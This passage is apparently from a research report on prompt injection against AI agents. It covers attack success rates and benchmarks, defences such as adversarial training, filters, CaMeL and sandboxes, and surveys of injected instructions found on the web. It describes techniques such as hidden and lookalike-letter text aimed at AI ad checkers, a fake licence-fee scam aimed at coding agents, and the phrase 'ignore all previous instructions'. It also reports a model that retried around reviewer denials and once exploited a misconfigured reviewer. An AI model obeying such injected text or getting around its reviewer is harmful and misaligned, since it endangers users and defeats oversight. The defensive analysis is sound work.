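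## How often do injections succeed, and what lowers the rate?

Published attack success rates for recent models range from zero to more than 90%. Some models are much easier to hijack than others, but the rates also vary because testers measure different things. The same model can score well below 1% in one test and above 8% in another. Developers have lowered the rates considerably since 2025, mostly through training and filters. The harm that the remaining successes can cause depends on what the agent can do and who or what can stop it.

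### What the percentage measures

An attack success rate depends on which attacks the testers choose, which tools they give the agent, how many tries they allow at each task and what result they count as a success. Any of these choices can change the rate severalfold.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes safety tests of the company's flagship model of September 2026, reports that robustness to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in an internal test. At 99.79%, about one attack in 480 succeeds. The card also reports an attack success rate of 8.5% for Astra on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI systems.

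The internal figure is the average success rate of single queries, with attacks from an automated system. Gray Swan's figure is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, using attacks selected from its competitions. Repetition explains only part of the gap, because 15 independent attempts, each with a 0.21% chance of success, would produce at least one success about 3% of the time. Harder attacks and different tasks presumably explain the rest.

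Testers can report two different success rates from the same data. VentureBeat distinguishes the share of attempts that succeed from the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose a tester tries ten attacks in each of 100 scenarios, and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over ten scenarios. The success rate is 2% per attempt and 10% per scenario.

Testers also disagree about when an attack has succeeded. Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* says that some benchmarks judge an agent's individual tool calls without running them in a real environment. Such a benchmark would count a command to download malware as a successful attack even if the download would have failed.

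### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as in the earlier calculation for Lupinacci and colleagues' malware. If an assistant reads 100 hostile emails and each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A success rate that seems negligible for a single email can therefore be a serious problem for someone who receives many.

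In real tests, the chance of success rises more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for an Anthropic model from late 2025, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for two newer models. The last column below shows the formula's prediction from the rate for one attempt.

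| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured chance of a success | Chance if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks never succeed in half of them and succeed 2% of the time in the rest. The average is still 1% per attempt, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeds in only about 43% of scenarios, because repetition doesn't help in the first half.

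Dependence between attempts can also favour the attacker, who may learn from each failure. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single prompts with longer conversations on 15 models. When the attacker could continue the conversation, the success rate rose from 3.6% to 16.2% against Claude Opus 4.6 and from 2.7% to 24.7% against GPT-5.4, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. These attacks appear to have come from the user's side, which makes them closer to jailbreaks than to indirect injections.

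An attacker who plants text in a web page usually can't see the model's answer or reply to it, but he can test the text on his own copy of the product first and publish only the version that works. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-Red, a model it trains to find injections that work on its other models. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red practised in simulation, then attacked a real vending machine that an AI agent ran in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, including cutting a product's price to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

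When an attacker tests injections before using one, the success rate of the version he chooses matters more than the average across all his attempts. If that version works on one person's agent, it will probably work on many others, because they run the same model.

### The newest figures from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) makes a slightly weaker claim, that Opus 5.5 did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the document. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

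Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text in user messages among the changes in behaviour that developers may need to address. Pasted text is hard for any model to handle because it is labelled as coming from the user even if a stranger wrote it.

Opus 5's baseline was already low. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded against it within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The lowest rate for another company's model was 16.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark, and the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%. Anthropic, which makes Opus, published the comparison and had an interest in the result, but Gray Swan supplied the benchmark.

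OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra only as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the system card reports injection success rates within 15 attempts of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Anthropic's comparison, which allowed the same number of attempts but apparently used a different set of attacks, puts Sol at 20.0%. Because of this difference, comparing Astra's 8.5% with Opus 5's 2.0% does not show that Astra is four times as easy to hijack.

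In a more unusual test, OpenAI also gave agents a browsing task on a machine with no internet connection, where they could find a simulated message board. Messages there encouraged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI had revised the test repeatedly to provoke such behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use. Even so, Sol had scored above 97% on several ordinary tests of indirect injection, and those scores were a poor guide to its behaviour here.

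Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) covers Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model that Anthropic released in October for quick, repetitive work. Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models at resisting adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but it did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, another model in the Astra family, resisted 97.13% of indirect injections (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If that figure comes from the same internal test as Astra's 99.79%, Sol fails about 14 times as often. Switching an agent to a cheaper model may therefore make the agent easier to hijack.

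### Competitions and outside tests

In public competitions, people find weaknesses that a fixed test would miss. Participants in a 2025 competition submitted more than 1.8 million adversarial prompts in a month against agents in simulated workplaces. The organisers then built a benchmark from the most effective attacks, and every agent of the time failed it.

Gray Swan's later Indirect Prompt Injection Arena was more relevant to malware, because participants had to plant their instructions in content an agent read while working for someone else. Dziemian (2026), of Gray Swan, says the company designed the arena with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and with developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, they had to make the agent do something harmful and keep the user from noticing.

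About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. The rate varied from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates understate how often the agents obeyed, because attacks that the user could notice didn't count. They also average over skilled and unskilled attackers. When OpenAI rebuilt the arena and used GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, while human attackers had succeeded in only a small share of the same set.

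PromptArmor, which sells protection against these attacks, tests agents on longer office jobs, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its researchers take tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and insert attacks modelled on ones they have found in real products. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports the results with five attempts per case. The table lists some of them alongside the Gray Swan figures.

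| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | FrontierBreach, 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 2.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% (OpenAI's card) | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% (Anthropic's card) | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% (Anthropic's card), 27.0% (OpenAI's card) | 33.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | – | 91.4% |

Opus 5 has a clear lead over Astra in the middle column but not in the last, where the margins of error (about four points either way) overlap. Opus 5's rate is also five times as high on FrontierBreach as on the other test, with a third as many attempts. PromptArmor gains from showing that models remain vulnerable, and it designed its attacks to beat the newest models. However, GPT-5.6 Sol is much weaker than the other two on both tests, so benchmarks can identify large differences between models even if they can't settle small ones.

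A perfect score on a safety test may mean little. Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Claude Code's auto mode on 72 injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 runs succeeded. Rehberger then tried his own attack on Claude Code with Opus 5. The attack, which ended with the agent running his code, succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of attempts, although the sample was small.

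If the 720 runs had been independent, zero successes would have been compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. That limit applies only to attacks similar to the 72 the firm tried, and an attacker could try others.

### Coding, browsing and computer use

An agent's setting can affect the success rate as much as the model does. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave separate results for coding and for graphical computer use, where the agent looks at the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard. VentureBeat reports that an attack in a constrained coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. On a graphical desktop, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%.

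Browser agents used to be nearly as vulnerable. Without extra safeguards, attackers hijacked one based on Sonnet 4.6 in 50.7% of attempts and one based on Opus 4.8 (May 2026) in 31.5%, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic gives a rate of zero across 129 test scenarios for browser agents based on Opus 5. Agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface are still more vulnerable, and this kind of use accounted for most of Haiku 5.5's remaining weakness on Gray Swan's benchmark.

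One possible reason is that a screenshot may mix the user's document, an advertisement and a stranger's message in one image, whereas a coding agent often receives a file as the labelled result of a tool call.

The low rates for coding warrant more caution than the others because they conflict with demonstrated coding attacks. Friendly Fire and Rehberger's attack on auto mode both succeeded against Claude Code within months of good benchmark results. In both attacks, the agent did something that looked sensible for the task, and a test built around suspicious instructions may not cover such actions.

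The success rate also varies with the type of harm. Intelligibberish's *Your 'Safe' AI Model Isn't Safe When It Has Agency* (2026) summarises ClawSafety, a benchmark that puts agents through 64-turn conversations in fields such as healthcare administration and software engineering. Attempts to steal data succeeded 65% to 93% of the time, depending on the model, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials or carried out destructive actions. An overall average for that model would have hidden this difference between types of harm.

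None of these headline rates measures how often an injection delivers malware, though some of the benchmarks include relevant harms. Gray Swan's covers "system compromise" along with data theft and unauthorised payments, and PromptArmor's attack objectives include ransomware and running arbitrary code. The security company Lakera built its b3 benchmark from about 194,000 attempts by players of a hacking game, of which 10,900 worked. It covers malicious code execution and the insertion of phishing links, but it is one of the benchmarks that Snyk criticises for judging a model's output without running it.

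The 2025 studies by Lupinacci and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues still come closest to measuring how often injections deliver malware. They recorded whether agents ran malware or attackers' commands. For current models, readers can only infer that rate from tests that mostly measure other outcomes.

### Training and filters

Training and filters are both meant to stop the model from obeying injected instructions. OpenAI's main method is adversarial training, in which GPT-Red attacks a set of defending models and the process trains both. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works, and the defenders earn one when they resist and still finish the user's task, so they can't succeed by refusing everything.

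On OpenAI's hardest direct injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. One attack that had succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time worked on Sol less than 10% of the time. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

The main requirement is computing power, since OpenAI ran GPT-Red's training on the scale of some of its largest jobs of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that its latest models have saturated the usual robustness tests, scoring too close to perfect to show further progress. The company therefore has to keep developing stronger attackers, both to train its models and to test whether the training worked.

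Filters are separate programs that scan what the model reads or check what it is about to do. They can work much better in one product than in another. Anthropic's safeguards for browser agents had the largest measured effect of any defense here, cutting the success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5% per attempt. For Opus 4.6 on a graphical desktop, safeguards only reduced the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

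Filters need extra computation and sometimes block legitimate work. Cohen and colleagues' worm filter raised one false alarm in 66 emails, which would annoy anyone with a busy inbox. Microsoft uses a method called spotlighting, which needs less computation and marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. Spotlighting depends on the model treating marked text as untrusted, and Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can affect the model more than its label does.

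Attackers who adapt to a particular defence have defeated many of the published ones, including some that had scored almost perfectly against older attacks.

### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Another approach is to accept that injected text may fool a model and build the software so that a fooled model can't control what the software does next. The best-known design is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025.

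Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Anna the notes from yesterday's meeting. In CaMeL, one model receives only this request and writes a short program that finds the notes, looks up Anna's address, and sends them to her. If the program needs information from the notes, a second model, which has no tools, reads them. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it checks whether the rules allow the call to use data from those sources.

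An injection in the notes can make the second model return the wrong text, but it can't add a step to the program. If the recipient's address came from the notes instead of the address book, the software can block the message or ask the user whether to send it. This protection doesn't depend on the second model recognising the attack.

On AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark of simulated office tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this guarantee, while an unprotected system completed 84%. CaMeL therefore completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks, and it also required extra computation for a second model and the work of writing the rules. Microsoft's FIDES uses a related technique, information flow control, to prevent indirect injections "deterministically", as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it. That means fixed rules, rather than probabilities, decide whether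 an action may go ahead.

These designs work well for tasks whose steps follow from the user's request. They protect the model's actions better than its answers, so a summary could still contain an attacker's link. They also work poorly for coding agents, because a plan that ignored a project's README would often fail.

### Approval prompts

Approval prompts require the user's permission before the model acts, but the model can still try to follow an injected instruction. Anthropic's test with paid developers suggests that approval prompts alone remove little of the risk, and answering them takes the user time at every step.

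OpenAI measured an earlier stage of the process, whether agents seek confirmation when they should. It tested them in realistic office applications with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, both with and without a written policy on when to ask for confirmation. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of tasks without the policy and 8.0% with it. Astra's rate fell from 3.4% to 3.0%.

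The policy helped most with purchases, where it cut Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. The test measured carelessness rather than resistance to prompt injection, and an injected instruction might lead the model to act as if it already had permission. The policy is easy to add, but it does almost nothing for a model that is already careful.

A better confirmation prompt might give the user more information. According to Blockchain News, OpenAI's Safe Url shows users the exact information that ChatGPT is about to send to a third party and blocks the transmission unless they confirm it. A user who sees her own address in that message has a reason to refuse, but a developer who sees a command to run a "compatibility checker" can't tell from the name what the program will do.

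Developers increasingly let a second model decide whether to approve an agent's actions, as in Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review. This saves the user's attention, and boredom doesn't affect the review. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has added another classifier, which screens a coding agent's actions before they run.

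Rehberger and the AI Now Institute showed that a reviewing model can be fooled as well. The agent may also try to get around a denial. In another of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did so with denials from auto-review in 5% of runs at its highest effort setting. It usually retried a similar command, but in 0.3% of runs it exploited a gap in a badly configured reviewer. Astra made no such attempt.

### Sandboxes, network limits and package allow-lists

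A sandbox reduces the harm from each successful injection, but it doesn't lower the success rate because it doesn't change how often the model obeys. The clearest measurement of this protection is AgentWorm's complete failure against OpenClaw's own sandbox. Few users had effective controls switched on, which suggests that they find the restrictions inconvenient or don't know about them.

Anthropic now publishes an open-source sandbox that a company's security staff can inspect. In a sandbox, some legitimate work fails until someone grants the agent access to the files or services it needs, and each exception weakens the sandbox.

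How well network limits work depends on which sites are approved. In three of the attacks described above, on GitHub Copilot, Agentforce and Antigravity, the approved list included a service the attacker could use or a domain he could buy. A list of specific addresses is safer than one that approves a whole hosting service, but someone has to maintain it.

A package allow-list restricts an agent to software packages that someone has approved. It would stop an agent from installing an unknown "compatibility checker", but it might not stop the attack by Trail of Bits, in which the project's lock file pointed to an altered copy of a legitimate package. To catch that, the list must also specify where each package comes from and record its checksum, a value computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. The drawback is that developers have to wait for approval whenever they need a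 new package.

### Can anyone solve the problem?

According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025), OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection was a persistent threat unlikely to disappear soon. David C doubts that anyone will ever fix it completely. The progress since then is consistent with both views, because an attacker who keeps trying can still succeed against a model that fails once in 480 attempts.

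Others think the pessimists are focusing on the wrong part of the system. CaMeL supports Kodem's argument for a boundary around the model, at least for some tasks and with moderate drawbacks. *Prompt Injection Evals* (Mikhalev, 2026) tested six models behind a single boundary and reports that nothing left the company. On this view, a developer can assume the model will occasionally follow injected instructions and still build a safe product.

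The two positions are compatible, since one is about whether the model follows injected instructions and the other is about what happens afterwards. They lead to different advice mainly when restrictions would defeat the agent's purpose, as they often would for a coding agent. The success rate still matters a great deal for coding agents, and published rates have been least reliable for them.

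## What injected instructions have been found in real use?

Website owners, job advertisers, pranksters and criminals have put thousands of injected instructions on public web pages. Most are requests for an AI system to write nonsense, avoid using the page's content or reveal that it is a machine. A few are requests to delete files, hand over secret keys or send money. Four studies of such pages describe no request to download and install malware, though a July 2026 scam aimed at coding agents came close.

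All of these count as planted attempts. The text was on the web, but nobody has shown that a stranger's model obeyed it.

### How common are they?

Khodayari and colleagues give the best estimate of how common injected instructions are on web pages. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They used 3,963 search phrases, mostly variations on an order to ignore earlier instructions, and found 12,075 confirmed injections. These were on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about 8 pages per million addresses.

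The rest of their 15,387 injections come from Censys and Shodan, two indexes of internet-connected servers. The researchers retrieved only servers that matched their phrases, so these results add variety but can't show how common injections are. The whole collection covers 11,722 pages on 2,042 hosts.

Page counts exaggerate how many people inject instructions, because much of the text is copied. 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. The most common one, a request for random numbers, appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts. A request for a story about some topic appears on 1,463 pages, all on two hosts. Another template, which asks for the same fixed text over and over, appears on 1,018 hosts, half the total. Perhaps one operator runs all of those servers, or their owners copied the same settings.

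About 81% of the injections in Common Crawl came from the sites' own operators. Another 18% were in material that a platform publishes for others, such as job advertisements. The remaining 220, or under 2%, were in comments and other posts by users. This small group deserves more attention than its size suggests, because an attacker who wants to reach a trusted site's readers doesn't control the site and would probably use comments.

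About 87% of the injections are invisible to human visitors. Site owners can have an innocent reason to hide them, because visitors don't need to see a message meant for machines. The injections also tend to stay up for a long time. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an injection then.

The figure of 8 per million is a minimum. A keyword search misses injections that are disguised, written in another language or put in an image. Common Crawl also leaves out most pages behind a login, and a site can show an injection only to AI agents.

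A careless count of malicious injections can include harmless instructions. For example, Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report on malicious injections, opens by telling AI agents to treat the article as educational and not to follow the commands in it.

### What the instructions ask for

Khodayari and colleagues grouped similar texts and labelled each group by its apparent purpose. One text can have several purposes, so the rows below add up to more than 15,387.

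| Purpose | Injections | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Write random numbers, or one word millions of times |
| Protect data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Don't train on this page or reuse personal details |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a telltale phrase in a form or application |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do another |
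| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise a product, cite a page, favour a job candidate |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt or secret keys |

Most injected instructions found in real use are part of a dispute between people who publish on the web and companies that scrape their pages. One musician tells AI systems not to learn from his song. An employer uses a job advertisement to tell any AI writing an application to include a phrase that reveals the applicant used AI. Even the largest group, instructions meant to disrupt AI systems, consists mainly of requests for nonsense output, which can spoil a scraper's data but is little threat to someone reading a summary.

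Google found a similar mixture when it searched Common Crawl for an April 2026 report. It sorted the instructions it found into pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, search-engine promotion, attempts to keep AI agents away, data theft and destruction. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading, apparently to waste their resources. Google found few attempts at data theft, and the example it gives is a website author's experiment.

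### How close do they come to malware?

Khodayari and colleagues have no category for malware delivery, and none of the real texts in their table of examples contains an instruction to install a program or recommend a malicious download. Because they labelled groups of similar texts, they could have put a rare exception among those with an unclear purpose, though it would have to be very rare for them to miss it entirely.

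The most dangerous texts in the collection contain destructive commands, such as deleting files or database tables. There are 157 of these on 24 hosts, about 1% of the total. An agent with access to a command line could do serious damage by running one. Google found similar commands and thought they were unlikely to succeed. It judged that the people who wrote them were mostly individuals running experiments or playing pranks.

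Unit 42 describes a page whose injected text contains a command to delete the whole file system and instructions for the model to run a "fork bomb", a tiny program that keeps copying itself until the computer runs out of resources. The fork bomb is harmful software, but it is a single line that any programmer could look up. Unit 42 thinks the page's author wanted to stop AI systems from collecting data from the site, so the target was probably a scraper.

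Another 598 injections, on 18 hosts, contain instructions for the agent to contact an outside address. Downloading malware also starts with that step, but in the example Khodayari and colleagues give, the agent only has to send its model name and the answer to a sum, so the site's owner can tell that the visitor was an AI.

Attempts to make a model relay harmful content to its users are easier to find. Unit 42 describes a site that impersonates a well-known betting company, with footer text that presents it as the only trusted source. An AI search engine that treated this text as true would send its users to a phishing site. The attacker could use the same technique to offer them malware.

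In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reported two more cases of impersonation. One was a site posing as DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. According to Infosecurity Magazine's article of the same title, hidden text on the site instructed agents to treat it as the authoritative DeBank and rank it first.

The other case targeted coding agents through documentation for a fake Python library called requests-secure-v2 (Paganini, 2026, *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*). According to Infosecurity Magazine, the page told any agent working on a coding task that it needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, then explained how to pay the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The key was worthless, and the site also tried to cheat human developers.

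This scam was close to a malware attack. The attackers had a page designed to attract coding agents, a plausible technical problem and a request that sounded like part of the job. They asked for money, but could have used much the same story to get the agent to install a malicious package. Installing a package is more routine for a coding agent than making a payment, so the agent might have been more likely to comply.

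### Comparing the reports

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* reports findings by the security company Forcepoint. Google and Forcepoint published their reports in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. The two reports differ considerably in their methods and conclusions, as do the others.

| Report | Source | Method | Gravest finding |
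|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Common Crawl, Censys, Shodan | Phrase search, then human checks | Commands to delete files and databases |
| Unit 42 | Its company's telemetry | Case studies, classified by intent | File deletion and a fork bomb |
| Google | Common Crawl | Phrase search, sorting by Gemini, then human review | Commands to delete a user's files |
| Sewani | Forcepoint's telemetry | Four trigger phrases, then case studies | File deletion and a $5,000 payment |
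| Zscaler | Malicious websites it observed | Case studies and a test with 26 models | A payment scam aimed at coding agents |

(Telemetry is data that a company's own systems collect.)

Palo Alto Networks, which owns Unit 42, sells protection against these attacks, as do Forcepoint and Zscaler. The reports by Unit 42 and Sewani promote their companies' products. This gives them a reason to describe a handful of odd web pages as a campaign, though it doesn't make their examples false. Google has a different interest, because it wants people to trust its Gemini models. Khodayari and colleagues don't advertise a product.

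The reports also overlap, so adding up their cases would count some of them twice. Unit 42 and Sewani both describe a page with instructions for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 also shares a case with Khodayari and colleagues, a text with instructions for a model to print the word "cabbage" five million times.

Unit 42 rates the severity of each injection by its author's apparent intent. It rates an order to delete a database "critical" even if the order sits on an obscure site and no model has ever followed it. Unit 42 explains that it has limited evidence of which techniques succeed. The rating therefore helps in judging what would happen if a powerful agent obeyed, but it doesn't measure how likely that is.

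In Unit 42's data, 14.2% of the attacks aimed to destroy data, while destructive commands made up about 1% of the academic collection. The two studies use different categories, but that alone can't explain so large a gap. Unit 42 gives percentages without totals, and its telemetry isn't a random sample of the web. It also found that 37.8% of injections were in plain view, while Khodayari and colleagues found very few that a visitor could see.

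Several of Sewani's ten cases look like jokes or exercises, though he treats them as serious attacks. One contains a demand for a secret key and an instruction to the AI not to reveal "the flag", a term from hacking contests in which players search for a hidden code. Another appears in the page's source code under the heading "AI funnies", which Sewani takes for camouflage. A third is a request for a poem about corn. Even the demand for $5,000 is hard to classify, because Unit 42 lists a payment account whose name begins with "shifty".

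He concludes that every attack ends with "a real-world action". The report shows ten pages containing injected text, but it doesn't show an agent acting on any of it. Google's view that most authors were experimenting or joking fits the examples better, though a prank that deletes someone's files would still be serious.

### Do models obey these texts?

In the summarising test by Khodayari and colleagues, models followed the injected instructions 1.6% of the time, and most of these cases involved the smallest models. Size here means the number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. The last column shows how often a model pointed out the injection.

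| Models | Runs | Successes | Success rate | Injection noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 small (up to 8 billion parameters) | 1,200 | 50 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 5 medium | 2,000 | 12 | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| 3 large (70 billion or more) | 1,200 | 14 | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| 2 closed-source (size unknown) | 800 | 5 | 0.6% | 25.1% |

When pages were converted to plain text, the small models followed the injected instructions 8% of the time. The researchers' explanation is that the conversion removes the evidence that a passage was hidden. The HTML code shows that a sentence was in a comment or had a font size of zero, but in plain text the same sentence looks like part of the article. The combination of a small model and plain text did worst, which matters for developers who use a small, cheap model to read pages in bulk and strip the code to save space.

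The results probably overstate the danger because many of the "successes" were harmless, such as a summary that switched to German. The models also had no tools, so one that followed a file-deletion command could only have written about it. But the results probably understate the danger too, because most of the texts made no effort to fit the task. Someone who summarises a page has no reason to want random numbers, so a model can easily recognise such a request as out of place.

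The two main figures give a rough idea of the risk from ordinary browsing. An assistant that opened a million of these addresses at random would find about eight pages with an injection. At a success rate of 1.6%, it would probably follow none of the injections (the expected number is about 0.13). But agents don't browse at random, and an attacker's page can be rare as long as it appears when the right agent searches for the right thing.

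Zscaler's fake library shows how much that can change an attack's chance of success. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Zscaler tested its own agent on the sites with 26 models, and four made the fraudulent payment. That 15% is a share of models rather than runs, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.6%. Still, unlike most of the texts in the academic collection, the scam gave the agent a believable reason to act, as Liu and colleagues' rule files did, and targeted agents that were able to make the payment.

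The four payments were a demonstration, since Zscaler controlled the agent. The websites themselves were planted attempts, but they don't show that any developer's agent paid.

### Are attacks increasing?

Google repeated its search on several editions of Common Crawl and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that rate, the number would triple in a year (1.32⁴ is about 3). But Google gives no counts. The increase could be from 2,500 pages to 3,300, or from only 25 to 33, and an increase of eight pages could easily be chance or the work of one person.

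The malicious category also included the crude experiments and deletion commands described above, so a rise doesn't necessarily mean that more criminals are involved. Google saw little use of the more advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. It expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication soon, because AI systems can now do more for an attacker who controls them and criminals can use agents to automate their own work. Both reasons are sensible, but the 32% figure adds little support to the forecast.

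Sewani thinks attackers have begun to produce injections with shared tools, because he found the same wording on several sites. If he is right, the shared tools would be better evidence of an organised threat. He also suggests that attackers spread one text widely as a standard probe, to find out which AI systems are vulnerable before they use something worse.

Repeated wording is weak evidence of coordination. Khodayari and colleagues found far more repetition, with 54 templates behind nearly all their cases, and say that their data doesn't show coordination. People often copy jokes, anti-scraping notices and website settings from one another, and "ignore all previous instructions" is so well known that two strangers could easily write almost the same injection.

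Google found one long, elaborate prompt for promoting a business in AI answers that seemed to come from an automated tool. It looked like the output of search-engine optimisation (SEO) software, which helps websites rank higher in search results. SEO customers already wanted to influence machines, so it isn't surprising that SEO tools adapted early. The same software could place text that recommends a malicious download, but Google's example was marketing.

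### Text that tries to get past AI checkers

Some injections target systems meant to stop harmful content. Unit 42 first reported such a case in December 2025, and it is the most elaborate in any of these collections. A web page advertised "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement.

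Most of the injected instructions carried the same message, that the page had already passed its checks, but disguised it in different ways. Some were invisible to a reader because the text was tiny, transparent or off the edge of the screen. Others swapped ordinary letters for lookalikes from another alphabet, which defeats a filter that searches for particular words. Several repeated the message in other languages. In one group, a script assembled the text after the page had loaded, with a delay long enough that a quick scan would have finished.

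The attackers numbered these attempts as "layers" in the code. They presumably tried many approaches because they didn't know which AI system would read the page. But repetition makes the attack easier to detect, because software can flag a page full of hidden text without interpreting it.

Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an ad checker in real use. The attempt was real and unusually determined, but its effect is unknown. Advertising companies could find out by checking their records to see whether their systems approved the page and why.

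An attacker could hide the same kind of message in malware to get it past a scanner that uses a language model. The malware would still arrive through an email, a download or a software package, and the injected text would only help it avoid detection. In the earlier formula for the chance of harm, this lowers b, the chance that a later safeguard stops the attack. The reviewing models in Friendly Fire let a malicious program through in a test, so language models can fail as safeguards.

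Fooling the language model helps an attacker only if the model's approval can overrule or replace traditional scanners. These scanners compare files with known malware or watch what a program does when it runs, and a sentence in English has no effect on either method.

Two of Sewani's cases could get harmful content past an AI checker by stopping it from giving an answer, without persuading it that the content is safe. One is an instruction not to analyse the page's code. The other contains a string that imitates an internal control code for Anthropic's models, with a request for a refusal. If the software publishes or runs anything the model hasn't rejected, a missing answer has the same effect as approval. A developer can close that gap without improving the model, by treating a refusal as a failed check and sending the item to a person.

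## Has prompt injection delivered malware to real victims?

Prompt injection has probably delivered malware to real victims at least once. In early 2026, an attacker appears to have used a prompt injection in an issue title to run malicious code on a build system belonging to Cline, the maker of a coding agent. The code stole the credentials Cline used to publish its software, and someone then published a version that installed a program users hadn't requested. The evidence in the other well-known cases is weaker. Some of those attacks failed, and in others the malware was real but may not have needed a model to follow the attacker's instructions to reach anyone.

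The cases differ in whether there was an injection, whether a model followed it, whether unwanted code ran, and whether it harmed anyone outside a test.

### The AGENTS.md file in a Downloads folder

Forever Security, which monitors coding agents on its customers' computers, says it stopped one customer's agent partway through installing a malicious package. Its *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, traces the instruction to install the package to an AGENTS.md file aimed at OpenAI's Codex that was in the customer's Downloads folder.

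The package, function-color, came from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Marc David (2026) reports in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that two other security companies, Checkmarx and CloudSEK, have documented the campaign that included the package, so Forever is not the only source for the claim that it was malicious.

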